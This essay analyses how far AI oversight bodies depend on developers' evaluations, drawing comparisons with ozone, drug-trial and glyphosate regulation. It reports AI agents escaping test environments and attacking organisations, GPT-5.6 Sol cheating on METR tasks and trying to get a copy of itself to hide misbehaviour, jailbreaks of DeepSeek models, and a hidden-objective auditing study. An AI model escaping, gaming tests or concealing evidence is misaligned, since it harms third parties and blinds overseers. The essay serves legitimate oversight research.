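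Tucker and colleagues are therefore right about the newest hacking skills and the use of AI to write code, but their criticism is less convincing for long-term trends, because their own example, the doubling time, comes from an outside evaluator. The Panel's main fault is that it rarely tells readers which kind of evidence it is using. It does so in at least one footnote, where it attributes the number of ChatGPT users to OpenAI and warns that no provider publishes comparable figures across companies.

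In the Panel's defence, it had three months and a mandate to review existing research. Without evidence from developers, it could have told governments very little about models that only developers and their partners could use. But readers who know that a figure comes from the company selling the model can at least allow for that. A United Nations (2026) press release made the problem worse by quoting Amandeep Singh Gill, the official who coordinates the secretariat, as saying that the report's findings on unequal benefits were "independently verified". The Panel's members had independently reviewed the evidence but had not repeated the studies behind it.

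### Which secretariats kept their own judgement

Neither size nor expertise alone explains why some of these bodies could reach their own conclusions and others struggled to. The CDM struggled even though it had more than a hundred staff at its height, several times as many as the Ozone Secretariat, and they knew its rules very well.

The cases differ most clearly in whether the body received evidence that the people under scrutiny did not control. The ozone treaty had air measurements and the IAEA had its own samples, and each contradicted an official declaration. The CDM and the Seabed Authority could compare one report with another, but to discover what the reports left out, they usually needed an outsider with independent data or the patience to study the public records.

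Outside experts are also more useful when they have reasons to disagree with each other. Industry members helped the ozone panels because their companies had different interests. In the CDM, the buyer, the seller and the auditor could all gain from the same error. A secretariat can also be strict more easily if its income does not fall when it rejects something, which was true of the Ozone Secretariat and the IAEA but not of the CDM.

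Four older cases cannot show how much each condition matters, particularly since the ozone problem was easier than most. Governments could see that damage to the ozone layer would harm everyone, and companies found substitutes they could sell.

The UN Panel has knowledgeable members and takes no fees from developers. But without declarations of interests, outsiders cannot tell whether its members' ties to industry balance one another, as they did on the ozone panels. Its larger weakness is that it has no independent data on unreleased models. If a developer misreports what such a model can do, there is no equivalent of a measuring station in South Korea to provide contrary data. The Panel, or any future treaty secretariat, would need someone else with access to the models, such as a government institute or an outside evaluator, to supply that evidence. Until then, it can judge how well a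 developer's study was done, but it depends on the developer for evidence of what these models can do.

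## What AI oversight bodies can test without developers' help

Government testers could give the UN Panel and similar bodies independent evidence about AI models, but only if they can get it without developers' help. Whether they can do so depends mainly on which model they want to test.

A body with computing power and a few good engineers can test any model whose developer has published the weights. In September 2025, CAISI did this with three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, without DeepSeek's help. Its testers used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model then complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

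Public bodies can also use ordinary paid accounts to test closed models that are on sale. These accounts do not let them look inside the model or switch off its safeguards, and the developer may change the model before they finish. Testing unreleased models requires the developer's consent or legal compulsion, and checking how a company uses its models internally also requires logs, documents and interviews.

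The AI Office, CAISI and UK AISI all employ people who can test models, but their budgets and powers are very different.

| | AI Office | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Over 140 in 2026, including over 40 in the safety unit | Probably no more than about 80 | About 250 in August 2025, including about 90 technical staff |
| Money | €46.5 million, on a 2025 figure | About $15 million in fiscal 2026 | Almost six times CAISI's funding |
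| Power to demand access | Yes, since August 2026 | None | None |
| Own tests | Joint exercise in 2025; no known evaluation under the AI Act | Released models, and unreleased ones that companies share | Released models, and unreleased ones that companies share |
| Evidence from companies | Documents, incident reports and answers to formal requests | Whatever companies agree to provide | Whatever companies agree to provide |

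### The AI Office's staff and contractors

A Polish member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, replied in 2026 with the AI Office's staff numbers and said that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

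The safety unit's staff of forty is small for this job. Stein and colleagues estimate that each threat needs up to a dozen auditors. At that upper figure, the unit could cover about three threats if its staff did nothing but test. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units together needed at least 200 staff.

The EU AI Office has struggled to recruit. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, but the figure Virkkunen gave in 2026 suggests it fell short. Job advertisements from around 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. Recruits must be EU citizens, and some candidates took other jobs while waiting months for a decision. Applications for lead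 scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

The AI Office may gain more staff in 2027. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications for about 40 enforcement posts, which depend on the budget. Some recruits would run model evaluations, while others would be lawyers, paralegals or operations staff. The office can extend the initial one-year contracts to up to six years in total.

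The office also buys expertise. In 2025 it announced a tender worth €9.08 million for outside technical help, which the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes. Five of the six lots each cover one kind of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control over AI systems
- harmful manipulation
- sociotechnical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI

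Contractors on these lots hold workshops on how harm might occur, develop evaluation tools, write a standard procedure for assessing the risk, and monitor the risk over time. The sixth lot pays for software and infrastructure for testing AI agents.

METR holds the contract on loss of control, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. The contract gives the office expertise that does not come from a developer. It helps less with access, because METR has usually worked with unreleased models on terms that developers agreed to.

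The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise. It is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this. The Commission has separately promised to fund an EU evaluation capacity by 2027. The office has some of the people it needs to check developers' work and is still assembling the equipment.

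### What the AI Office can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and other information it needs to judge whether a company complies. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

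If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the AI Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The Commission may appoint outside experts, including panel members, to carry out the evaluation, provided they are independent of AI developers. The office could therefore bring in the testers it lacks without letting the company choose them.

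Under Article 93, the Commission can then tell a company to comply with its duties or reduce a risk, and in extreme cases to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The office has so far mainly used the first of these powers. It sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq. Some requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models already on the market. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and their training data.

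In October the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. The Commission had found the companies' voluntary accounts insufficient, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which relays a Euronews report. The Commission sent both companies further questions on 6 November.

In an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had occurred in Europe. It had learned of some from the press. She added that companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

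The AI Office cannot count past incidents by testing a model, which is strong evidence that it depends on developers. Anthropic, for example, reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had got into other organisations' systems. To check that number, the office would need the logs and enough people or software to search them.

Victims can provide some independent evidence. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that OpenAI's agents took during the July attack. The company could describe what the agents did to its own systems, but not what they did elsewhere or how often similar agents had tried and failed.

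By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had evaluated a model under Article 92 or appointed experts to do so. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies and was assessing their replies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to begin in December or January. Bloomberg also warned that the proceedings could increase tensions with the United States, where President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. Such pressure could make the Commission less willing to reject a company's account, even if the Commission's staff had good reasons to.

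### Models that are still inside the company

The Commission's powers may not cover the models that are hardest for it to test. The AI Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so some lawyers think it does not apply to the escapes. But Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official as saying that the rules would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, though not during testing. Even on this view, the Commission could act only after an escape had affected the market.

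The Act is also unclear about models that companies use only internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes the developer's "own use". An AI system that writes a company's code every day might therefore count as in service, or the company might call it research. The EU's code of practice expects companies to manage risks throughout a model's life, but Kwon and Casper read it as requiring detailed capability assessments only for released models, and little more than high-level policy documents for the rest.

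The office's right of access is therefore clearest for released models, which it can already test to some extent with an ordinary account. The right would be most useful for unreleased models, but a company could challenge its use on them in court.

Access would not solve everything. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are enough to show it and when to stop testing, without having to disclose that these are decisions. If a company reported that its model failed to complete a cyberattack, for example, the AI Office would draw different conclusions depending on whether the testers stopped after ten attempts or a thousand. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, so that regulators could see them without telling companies how to choose. She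 also notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

### Outside evaluators under the EU code

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but does not specify that an outsider must do it. That expectation comes from the code of practice, which developers can follow to demonstrate compliance. Virkkunen went further than this when telling reporters that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them.

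The code asks companies to have qualified, independent evaluators test such models in addition to their own staff. A company need not hire outsiders if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already met the code's conditions. It may also go ahead without them if it looked early enough and could not find suitable evaluators, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so companies might often be able to use this second exception.

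Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rule on evaluators. Meta has not signed, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

The evaluator usually works for the developer, so the European Commission's AI Office receives an evaluation that the developer commissioned. The office is now deciding how to judge evaluators. In June, the Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on what qualifications and independence evaluators should have, and nineteen organisations attended in July. The office's proposal, which is not final, would score evaluators on their knowledge of the risk, their skill at testing, and their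 freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants suggested changes to how the office would score financial and managerial independence, according to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October.

The office chose participants partly for their experience of evaluating models, so some may have advised on standards they will later have to meet. This is hard to avoid in such a small field. A published scoring system would give the office a reason to reject a report from an unqualified or conflicted evaluator without repeating the test, but it would not help the office find mistakes in a report from a high-scoring evaluator. The scores also would not cover the experts the Commission may appoint under Article 92, who have to meet separate requirements.

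### CAISI and UK AISI

Both institutes test unreleased models only under voluntary agreements, but UK AISI is much larger, with almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. If CAISI's budget is about $15 million, UK AISI's is a little under $90 million. If UK AISI still has about 250 staff, CAISI has at most about 80. CAISI, the American office, has the smaller budget even though most of the leading developers are American. The bills to enlarge it had not become law by early December.

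UK AISI recruited quickly because it could pay more than usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. Its founders also freed it from much government bureaucracy. By August 2025 it had about 90 technical staff, roughly twice as many people as the AI Office's whole safety unit had in 2026. At least two AI Office employees moved to UK AISI during 2025.

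The institute runs capability tests, human uplift studies and tests of safeguards. It has also found problems that nobody asked it to look for. In July 2026 it described 19 occasions across ten evaluation runs when AI agents took unsanctioned actions against real systems or people. Because its own staff ran these tests, they had the records and could reach their own conclusions.

OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several weaknesses that UK AISI found. Neither lists any from CAISI, according to Transformer. This is some evidence that UK AISI's tests found more weaknesses, but the companies decided what to include, and CAISI may have reported weaknesses to them privately. The public can no longer check this against CAISI's own assessments, because in June the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing them.

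CAISI still gets access to some models. It seems to have tested one of Anthropic's newest models a few days before the government's export controls took that model offline. But outsiders now know less about the terms of this access. In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website that described CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and gave no reason.

If a developer withdrew from its agreement with either institute, the institute could still test the developer's models after release. It would lose the chance to warn the government before release, and probably its access to versions without safeguards, which testers need to measure a model's most dangerous capabilities.

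### State offices in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to tell state officials about risks from their most advanced models, including models they use only internally. California's reports go to the Office of Emergency Services. New York's will go to a new office in its Department of Financial Services when the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

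Kwon and Casper compared the California and New York laws as they stood in January 2026. Both require companies to provide confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Neither requires the underlying evaluation data or provides a way to verify the summaries independently. Companies must also report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

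Suppose a developer uses a model for research and tells the California office that the model poses little risk of escaping human control. The office receives this conclusion and a short explanation, but not the test questions, the model's answers or the failed attempts, so it cannot tell whether the tests were demanding. It also cannot run its own tests, because only the developer's employees can use the model.

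The offices can still compare a company's summaries with one another and with its public statements. They might notice, for example, that a company reported no incidents in a quarter when another organisation accused its agents of an attack. California also protects some employees who report dangers, so the state has a source of information that the company does not control. Kwon and Casper found no such protection in the New York act. But New York requires developers to register, while California has no official list of the companies that should be reporting.

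Both offices would know more if the laws entitled them to the underlying data, but they would need people who could understand it. California's SB 813 may eventually produce licensed verifiers whom the state could consult, but it does not give the verifiers access to any developer's models.

### Countries without a leading developer

Most governments have neither the AI Office's powers nor UK AISI's staff. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* covers nineteen countries and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier developer. It finds that 90 of 136 provisions on evaluation provide for self-assessment, but this result depends heavily on how the researchers counted.

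The researchers searched laws, official guidance, national strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026, excluding defence and national security. They usually made one record for each section of a document. A section counted if it directed an identified actor to test an AI system or check a claim about it, and specified what to examine. A duty to hold a yearly audit did not count if the text did not specify what the auditor should examine. They then recorded who could do the assessment, listing a section under more than one heading if it offered a choice.

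A long guidance document can contribute more records than a short law. New South Wales accounts for 13 of Australia's 25 provisions, many of which concern the state's own use of AI. Only six of the 136 provisions are in binding law. The organisation assessing itself is also often not a developer, since 43 provisions apply to organisations that use AI systems and 40 to those that provide them. The two-thirds figure is good evidence that governments rarely ask for an outside check, but it does not mean that developers carry out two-thirds of all evaluations.

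According to the paper's abstract, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, although the detailed findings also list a South Korean law. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The researchers recorded legal powers but not staff or budgets, so their data cannot show which of the other institutes could catch an error in a developer's work.

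Governments can also get evidence as customers or bank supervisors, even if they have no AI regulator. Japan's guidelines on buying generative AI require suppliers to meet testing conditions before a ministry uses a system, and again after a major update. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects the banks it supervises to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. But this evidence will mostly be about the products a government buys, and a large developer may prefer losing a small customer to opening its unreleased models to inspection.

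### Where each body stands

The table grades each body by whether it merely uses developers' evaluations, relies on them but could check them, or depends on them. The grades are based on the public record and could change if a body's access or staff changes.

| Question | AI Office | CAISI | UK AISI | State offices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can a released model do? | Relies, for risks its staff and contractors can test | Uses, where it has run its own tests | Uses, for most risks it studies | Depend |
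| What can an unreleased model do? | Depends, until it secures access | Relies while it has access, otherwise depends | Relies while it has access, otherwise depends | Depend |
| What happens inside the company? | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depend |

The AI Office's grade for released models is the least certain. The office has technical staff, contractors and a right of access, but it has not yet publicly contradicted a developer on the basis of its own tests. An evaluation under Article 92 would be the first real evidence of what it can do. The office's grade for unreleased models could improve quickly if the Commission's reading of the law survives a challenge and the office's test environments work.

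All the bodies depend on developers to learn what happens inside the companies, apart from what victims, employees and journalists reveal. More testers would not change this much, because the evidence is in the companies' logs, not the models.

CAISI produced a useful comparison of DeepSeek's released models on a small budget, which counts against the strongest version of the dependence argument. But the best evidence that a public body can find what a developer missed comes from UK AISI, which has about 250 staff. It has found weaknesses in several of the most advanced models, with the companies' consent, and no office of twenty people has a comparable record.

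## Whether findings differ according to who produces the evaluation

UK AISI has found weaknesses that developers missed, but there are too few such cases to estimate how often evaluators disagree, and therefore how much harm comes from depending on others' evaluations. The best measurements of such differences come from medicine, where researchers have compared thousands of company-funded trials with independent ones.

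### Drug and device trials

Cochrane is a nonprofit network that reviews medical evidence. Its 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combines 75 papers that each compared manufacturers' studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Together these papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

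| Finding | Industry-sponsored compared with other studies (risk ratio) | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on efficacy favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would too. The last row means that sponsored studies more often drew conclusions that their own results did not support. Someone who read only the conclusions would therefore get a more favourable impression of the drug than someone who checked the data.

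The reviewers found no difference between sponsored and independent studies in how they assigned patients to treatments, followed them up and reported outcomes. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who received which treatment. Careless methods therefore do not explain the gap, and the reviewers concluded that sponsored research has a bias that the standard quality checks do not detect.

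The gap may come from the questions companies choose to study. A company can run a well-run trial that compares its drug with a weak dose of a rival's, and a quality checklist will not detect the problem. Companies may also pay mostly for large trials of drugs they already expect to succeed, in which case some of the gap reflects good selection rather than bias. The review compared existing studies, whose sponsors were not assigned at random, so it cannot separate these explanations. Cochrane rated the evidence on efficacy as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

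The pattern also appears in more recent, highly cited clinical trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials that industry funded alone and 80% of those it funded with others. Both figures are probably high partly because doctors tend to cite successful trials.

The row on harms matters most for AI oversight, since regulators mainly want to know whether a model is dangerous. It is also the weakest, because it rests on only four papers and the true ratio could be well below 1 or nearly 3. The drug evidence therefore provides a good deal of information about how companies report benefits but very little about how they report dangers.

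### The European assessment of glyphosate

The assessment of the weedkiller glyphosate shows what can happen when a regulator uses an applicant's analysis of a product's dangers. To renew a pesticide's approval in the EU, manufacturers submit their own studies and a review of the published research. One country's authorities write a draft assessment, which the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and other countries review. For glyphosate, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) wrote the part on human health. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, classified glyphosate as a probable carcinogen. BfR declared the same month that glyphosate was not carcinogenic.

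Nine members of the European Parliament later commissioned a study of how BfR had worked. Weber and Burtscher-Schaden (2019), in *Detailed Expert Report on Plagiarism and superordinated Copy Paste*, used software to compare the German assessment with the manufacturers' application. Stefan Weber is a plagiarism researcher, and Helmut Burtscher-Schaden works for GLOBAL 2000, an environmental group that campaigns against glyphosate.

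In the chapters on the companies' own studies, they found that 81.4% of the text matched the application. They did not call this plagiarism, because BfR had explained that it was reproducing the companies' summaries and had added its own comments in italics. In the chapters on published research, however, they classified 50.1% of the text as plagiarism. BfR had copied all 58 of the manufacturers' formal reliability ratings of individual studies and presented them as its own. It had also copied the description of how it had assessed the literature.

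The rating scale favoured the companies' studies. A study could get the top grade only if it followed Good Laboratory Practice, record-keeping standards that industry laboratories usually follow and academics usually do not. According to Weber and Burtscher-Schaden, BfR rated no published study of glyphosate as relevant or reliable.

Germany's environment agency handled the published research on environmental risks, and only 0.1% of its text on this was classified as plagiarism. The two agencies dealt with the same applicants, so the procedure did not force either to copy.

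BfR's *Glyphosate assessment*, a 2017 press release, responds to earlier versions of these accusations. BfR said that authorities everywhere reuse passages from applications once they have reviewed them, and that it had deleted or replaced many statements it found to be wrong. After IARC published its findings, BfR re-examined the original studies and wrote an addendum. It said this addendum, not the draft assessment, became the main basis for its judgement on cancer. It also listed authorities in the United States, Canada, Japan and elsewhere that had reached the same conclusion.

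BfR repeated much of this defence in 2019. It said that anyone looking for plagiarism should check EFSA's final conclusion instead of the draft, according to Seed World's *European Assessment Of Glyphosate Is Quality-Assured And Independent* (2019). Noichl (2019), one of the politicians who commissioned the study, wrote to BfR to object to its response.

BfR may have checked the text it copied and agreed with it, so the copying does not prove that its conclusions were wrong. The mouse studies provide better evidence of an effect. BfR at first relied on the manufacturers' statistics for these studies. When it reanalysed the data for the addendum, it found eight statistically significant increases in tumours, seven of which it had previously missed. Weber and Burtscher-Schaden say it missed them because the manufacturers had not used the statistical test that international guidelines recommend.

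BfR dismissed the increases as chance results and kept its conclusion. Relying on the applicants had therefore affected what BfR found in the data but not its decision. Weber and Burtscher-Schaden's evidence does not fully support their claim that copying explains the disagreement with IARC. IARC also considered commercial products that contain glyphosate, while the EU assessment focused on the active ingredient. The two bodies also ask different questions about risk.

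The case also suggests that disagreement from another body can bring such errors to light. BfR had the data and the skill to find the tumour increases from the start, but it looked again only after another public body disagreed. Independent scientists could not easily do the same work because most of the companies' studies were confidential. EFSA refused to release some of them until an EU court ruled against it, EUbusiness reports.

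Critics made a similar complaint about the next renewal. PAN Europe's *NGOs Challenge Glyphosate Re-approval in EU Court* quotes a toxicologist from a campaign group who says the assessors counted only 30 of 1,628 peer-reviewed studies as relevant and reliable. That figure alone does not show bias, because many of the studies may have been largely irrelevant to the assessors' questions.

### One scoring rule and three results

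When someone applies a different rule to the same data, an AI evaluation can change even more than the mouse studies did. In an evaluation published in June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time.

METR gives a model more than 100 software tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR records how often the model succeeds, fits a curve relating success to task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

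GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in it than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, so METR had to decide how to count these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
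| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose the model tries a long task ten times, solves it honestly three times, cheats four times and fails three times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If METR drops the four cheating attempts, the rate is three out of six, or 50%. Applying a different rule to many long tasks changes the task length at which the curve of success rates crosses 50%. Once the model passes more than half of even the longest tasks, that length is beyond anything METR has tested, and the estimate becomes a guess.

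Counting cheating as failure makes sense because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task. But this can understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating avoids assuming either that the model could have solved the task or that it couldn't, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

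METR published all three, so readers can see how much the result depends on the rule. An official who received only "11.3 hours" would conclude that the model was roughly level with the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6. She could not tell from that figure how often the model had cheated, how hard the evaluators had looked for cheating, or whether different instructions would have reduced it. METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

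METR concluded more broadly that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. The time horizon was not enough to establish this, so METR, an outside evaluator, relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and trusted other test scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer.

METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says this review did not change the post's conclusions or tone. However, OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information, and METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

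### What three developers disclosed

Developers' own reports contain many similar choices. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. Usually two of the three researchers assessed each test separately, and all three then settled any disagreements. They also invited the companies to object.

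Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and the other seven were met by none. No company gave an example question, fully described how it had drawn out the model's best performance, or stated what result would have changed its conclusion. Individual tests usually did worse than the combined figure of 16 suggests. OpenAI's best-documented test at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met only 5 of 19.

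The omissions affected what readers could conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its own earlier models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had answered a harder version of one test. Still, an official told that a model outperforms most specialists would ask very different questions from one told only that it outperforms the developer's previous model.

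OpenAI's report allows a rare comparison between a developer's result and an outsider's. The company tested o3 and an earlier model, o1, on virology questions written by SecureBio. It used a format in which each question had one correct answer to choose, and both models scored 59%. SecureBio later ran the test in the format it recommends, which requires a model to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio's version suggested substantial progress in a dangerous skill where OpenAI's had suggested none.

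OpenAI disclosed that it used the single-answer format, and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards, so there is no sign that OpenAI chose the easier test to hide anything. The easier format may have stopped distinguishing between the models. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) describes this effect mathematically, giving a question's power to distinguish between models as φ(θ − c)(1 − z), where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and z is how far developers or models already know the question, on a scale from 0 to 1. The function φ is largest when θ equals c. As models improve, an old question becomes too easy and contributes less, whoever wrote it.

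Agreement between evaluators is weaker evidence when they use the same test. If a developer and a government institute use the same outdated test, they will get the same misleading score. An oversight body learns more from a second evaluator that writes its own questions than from one that reuses the developer's.

The STREAM comparison has limits. It covers three reports that are now more than a year old, and Reed and colleagues think reporting has become more detailed over time. Reed and colleagues also helped to write STREAM. It appeared after the three reports, so the companies could not have followed it. A company can also have good reason to leave out a detail, since publishing some questions about weapons would be dangerous.

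### Where government testers and developers differed

Public comparisons of government and developer findings are mostly about safeguards. In November 2024, UK AISI and CAISI's predecessor published joint tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both institutes found that testers could usually get past the safeguards they examined. Anthropic's launch announcement a month earlier had mentioned the institutes' tests but not this result. The institutes added that the weakness was consistent with research on other companies' models.

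OpenAI described a clearer case in September 2025, in which CAISI and UK AISI found problems that the company's own testers had missed. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a person's behalf, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. UK AISI, which OpenAI had given access that ordinary users do not get, sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the company's protections against biological misuse.

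The published findings on capabilities have been easier to reconcile. OpenAI rated the cyber risk from o1 as low. In joint tests from December 2024, the US institute found that o1 solved 45% of a set of hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model it tried. The two findings are compatible because a model can improve and still pose little risk. But OpenAI and the institute used different challenges, so their findings agree only approximately.

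These cases suggest that a second team finds extra weaknesses more often than it contradicts a developer's figures. That would make sense, because a search for ways past a safeguard is never complete and each new team brings different ideas. It would also mean that an oversight body learns less from a developer's statement that it found no serious weakness than from a measured score. However, the cases are not a fair sample, because testers and companies are more likely to publicise a problem they have fixed than a month of testing that found nothing.

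### Faulty outside tests and privileged access

Tests made by outside organisations can also be flawed. SWE-bench, which academic researchers created, tests whether models can fix real faults in software and checks their answers automatically. In 2024 OpenAI paid software developers to screen the tasks and published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 meant to be reliable. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 tasks from this set that models often failed, and that at least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. The company also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which would inflate their scores.

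OpenAI stopped using the test and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder one from Scale AI. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and found many faulty tasks there too.

The audits show that developers can catch errors that outsiders have overlooked, and OpenAI had the computing power to see which tasks its models repeatedly failed. The audits are weaker evidence against outsiders, because OpenAI had itself approved the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to look for faults that lowered its models' scores, although it also reported faults that raised them. An oversight body that had taken either test at face value would have been misled about the models' coding ability, even if it was independent of developers.

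Developers can also see things that no outside test will reveal. OpenAI monitors how its staff use its models, and it told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol had misbehaved, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported this. But it warned that a future model with fewer visible problems might have learned to hide them, and that an ordinary test before release could not show whether it had. Embedded assessments, which give evaluators employee-like access, are meant to reduce the disadvantage of working from outside.

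In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. Only one team was in the weaker position, so the result is suggestive at best, but it implies that an outsider with limited access may find less than a developer's own staff, even if the outsider is more impartial.

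### An experiment that would settle it

Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of developer, outside and government evaluations of the same AI models. The closest large study, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts* (2025), examines who reports on which social effects, but does not test whether different groups would agree about the same model. Of its 248 sources published after a model's release, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 entirely from developers, and 20 from developers that tested both their own models and others'.

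A useful experiment would start with perhaps twenty models, half of them with a planted dangerous ability or hidden behaviour known only to the organisers. Teams from developers, outside evaluators and government institutes would examine the models with the same deadline and computing power. The organisers would randomly assign each team either ordinary accounts or access to the models' internals and records. Each team would write down beforehand what result would lead it to call a model dangerous.

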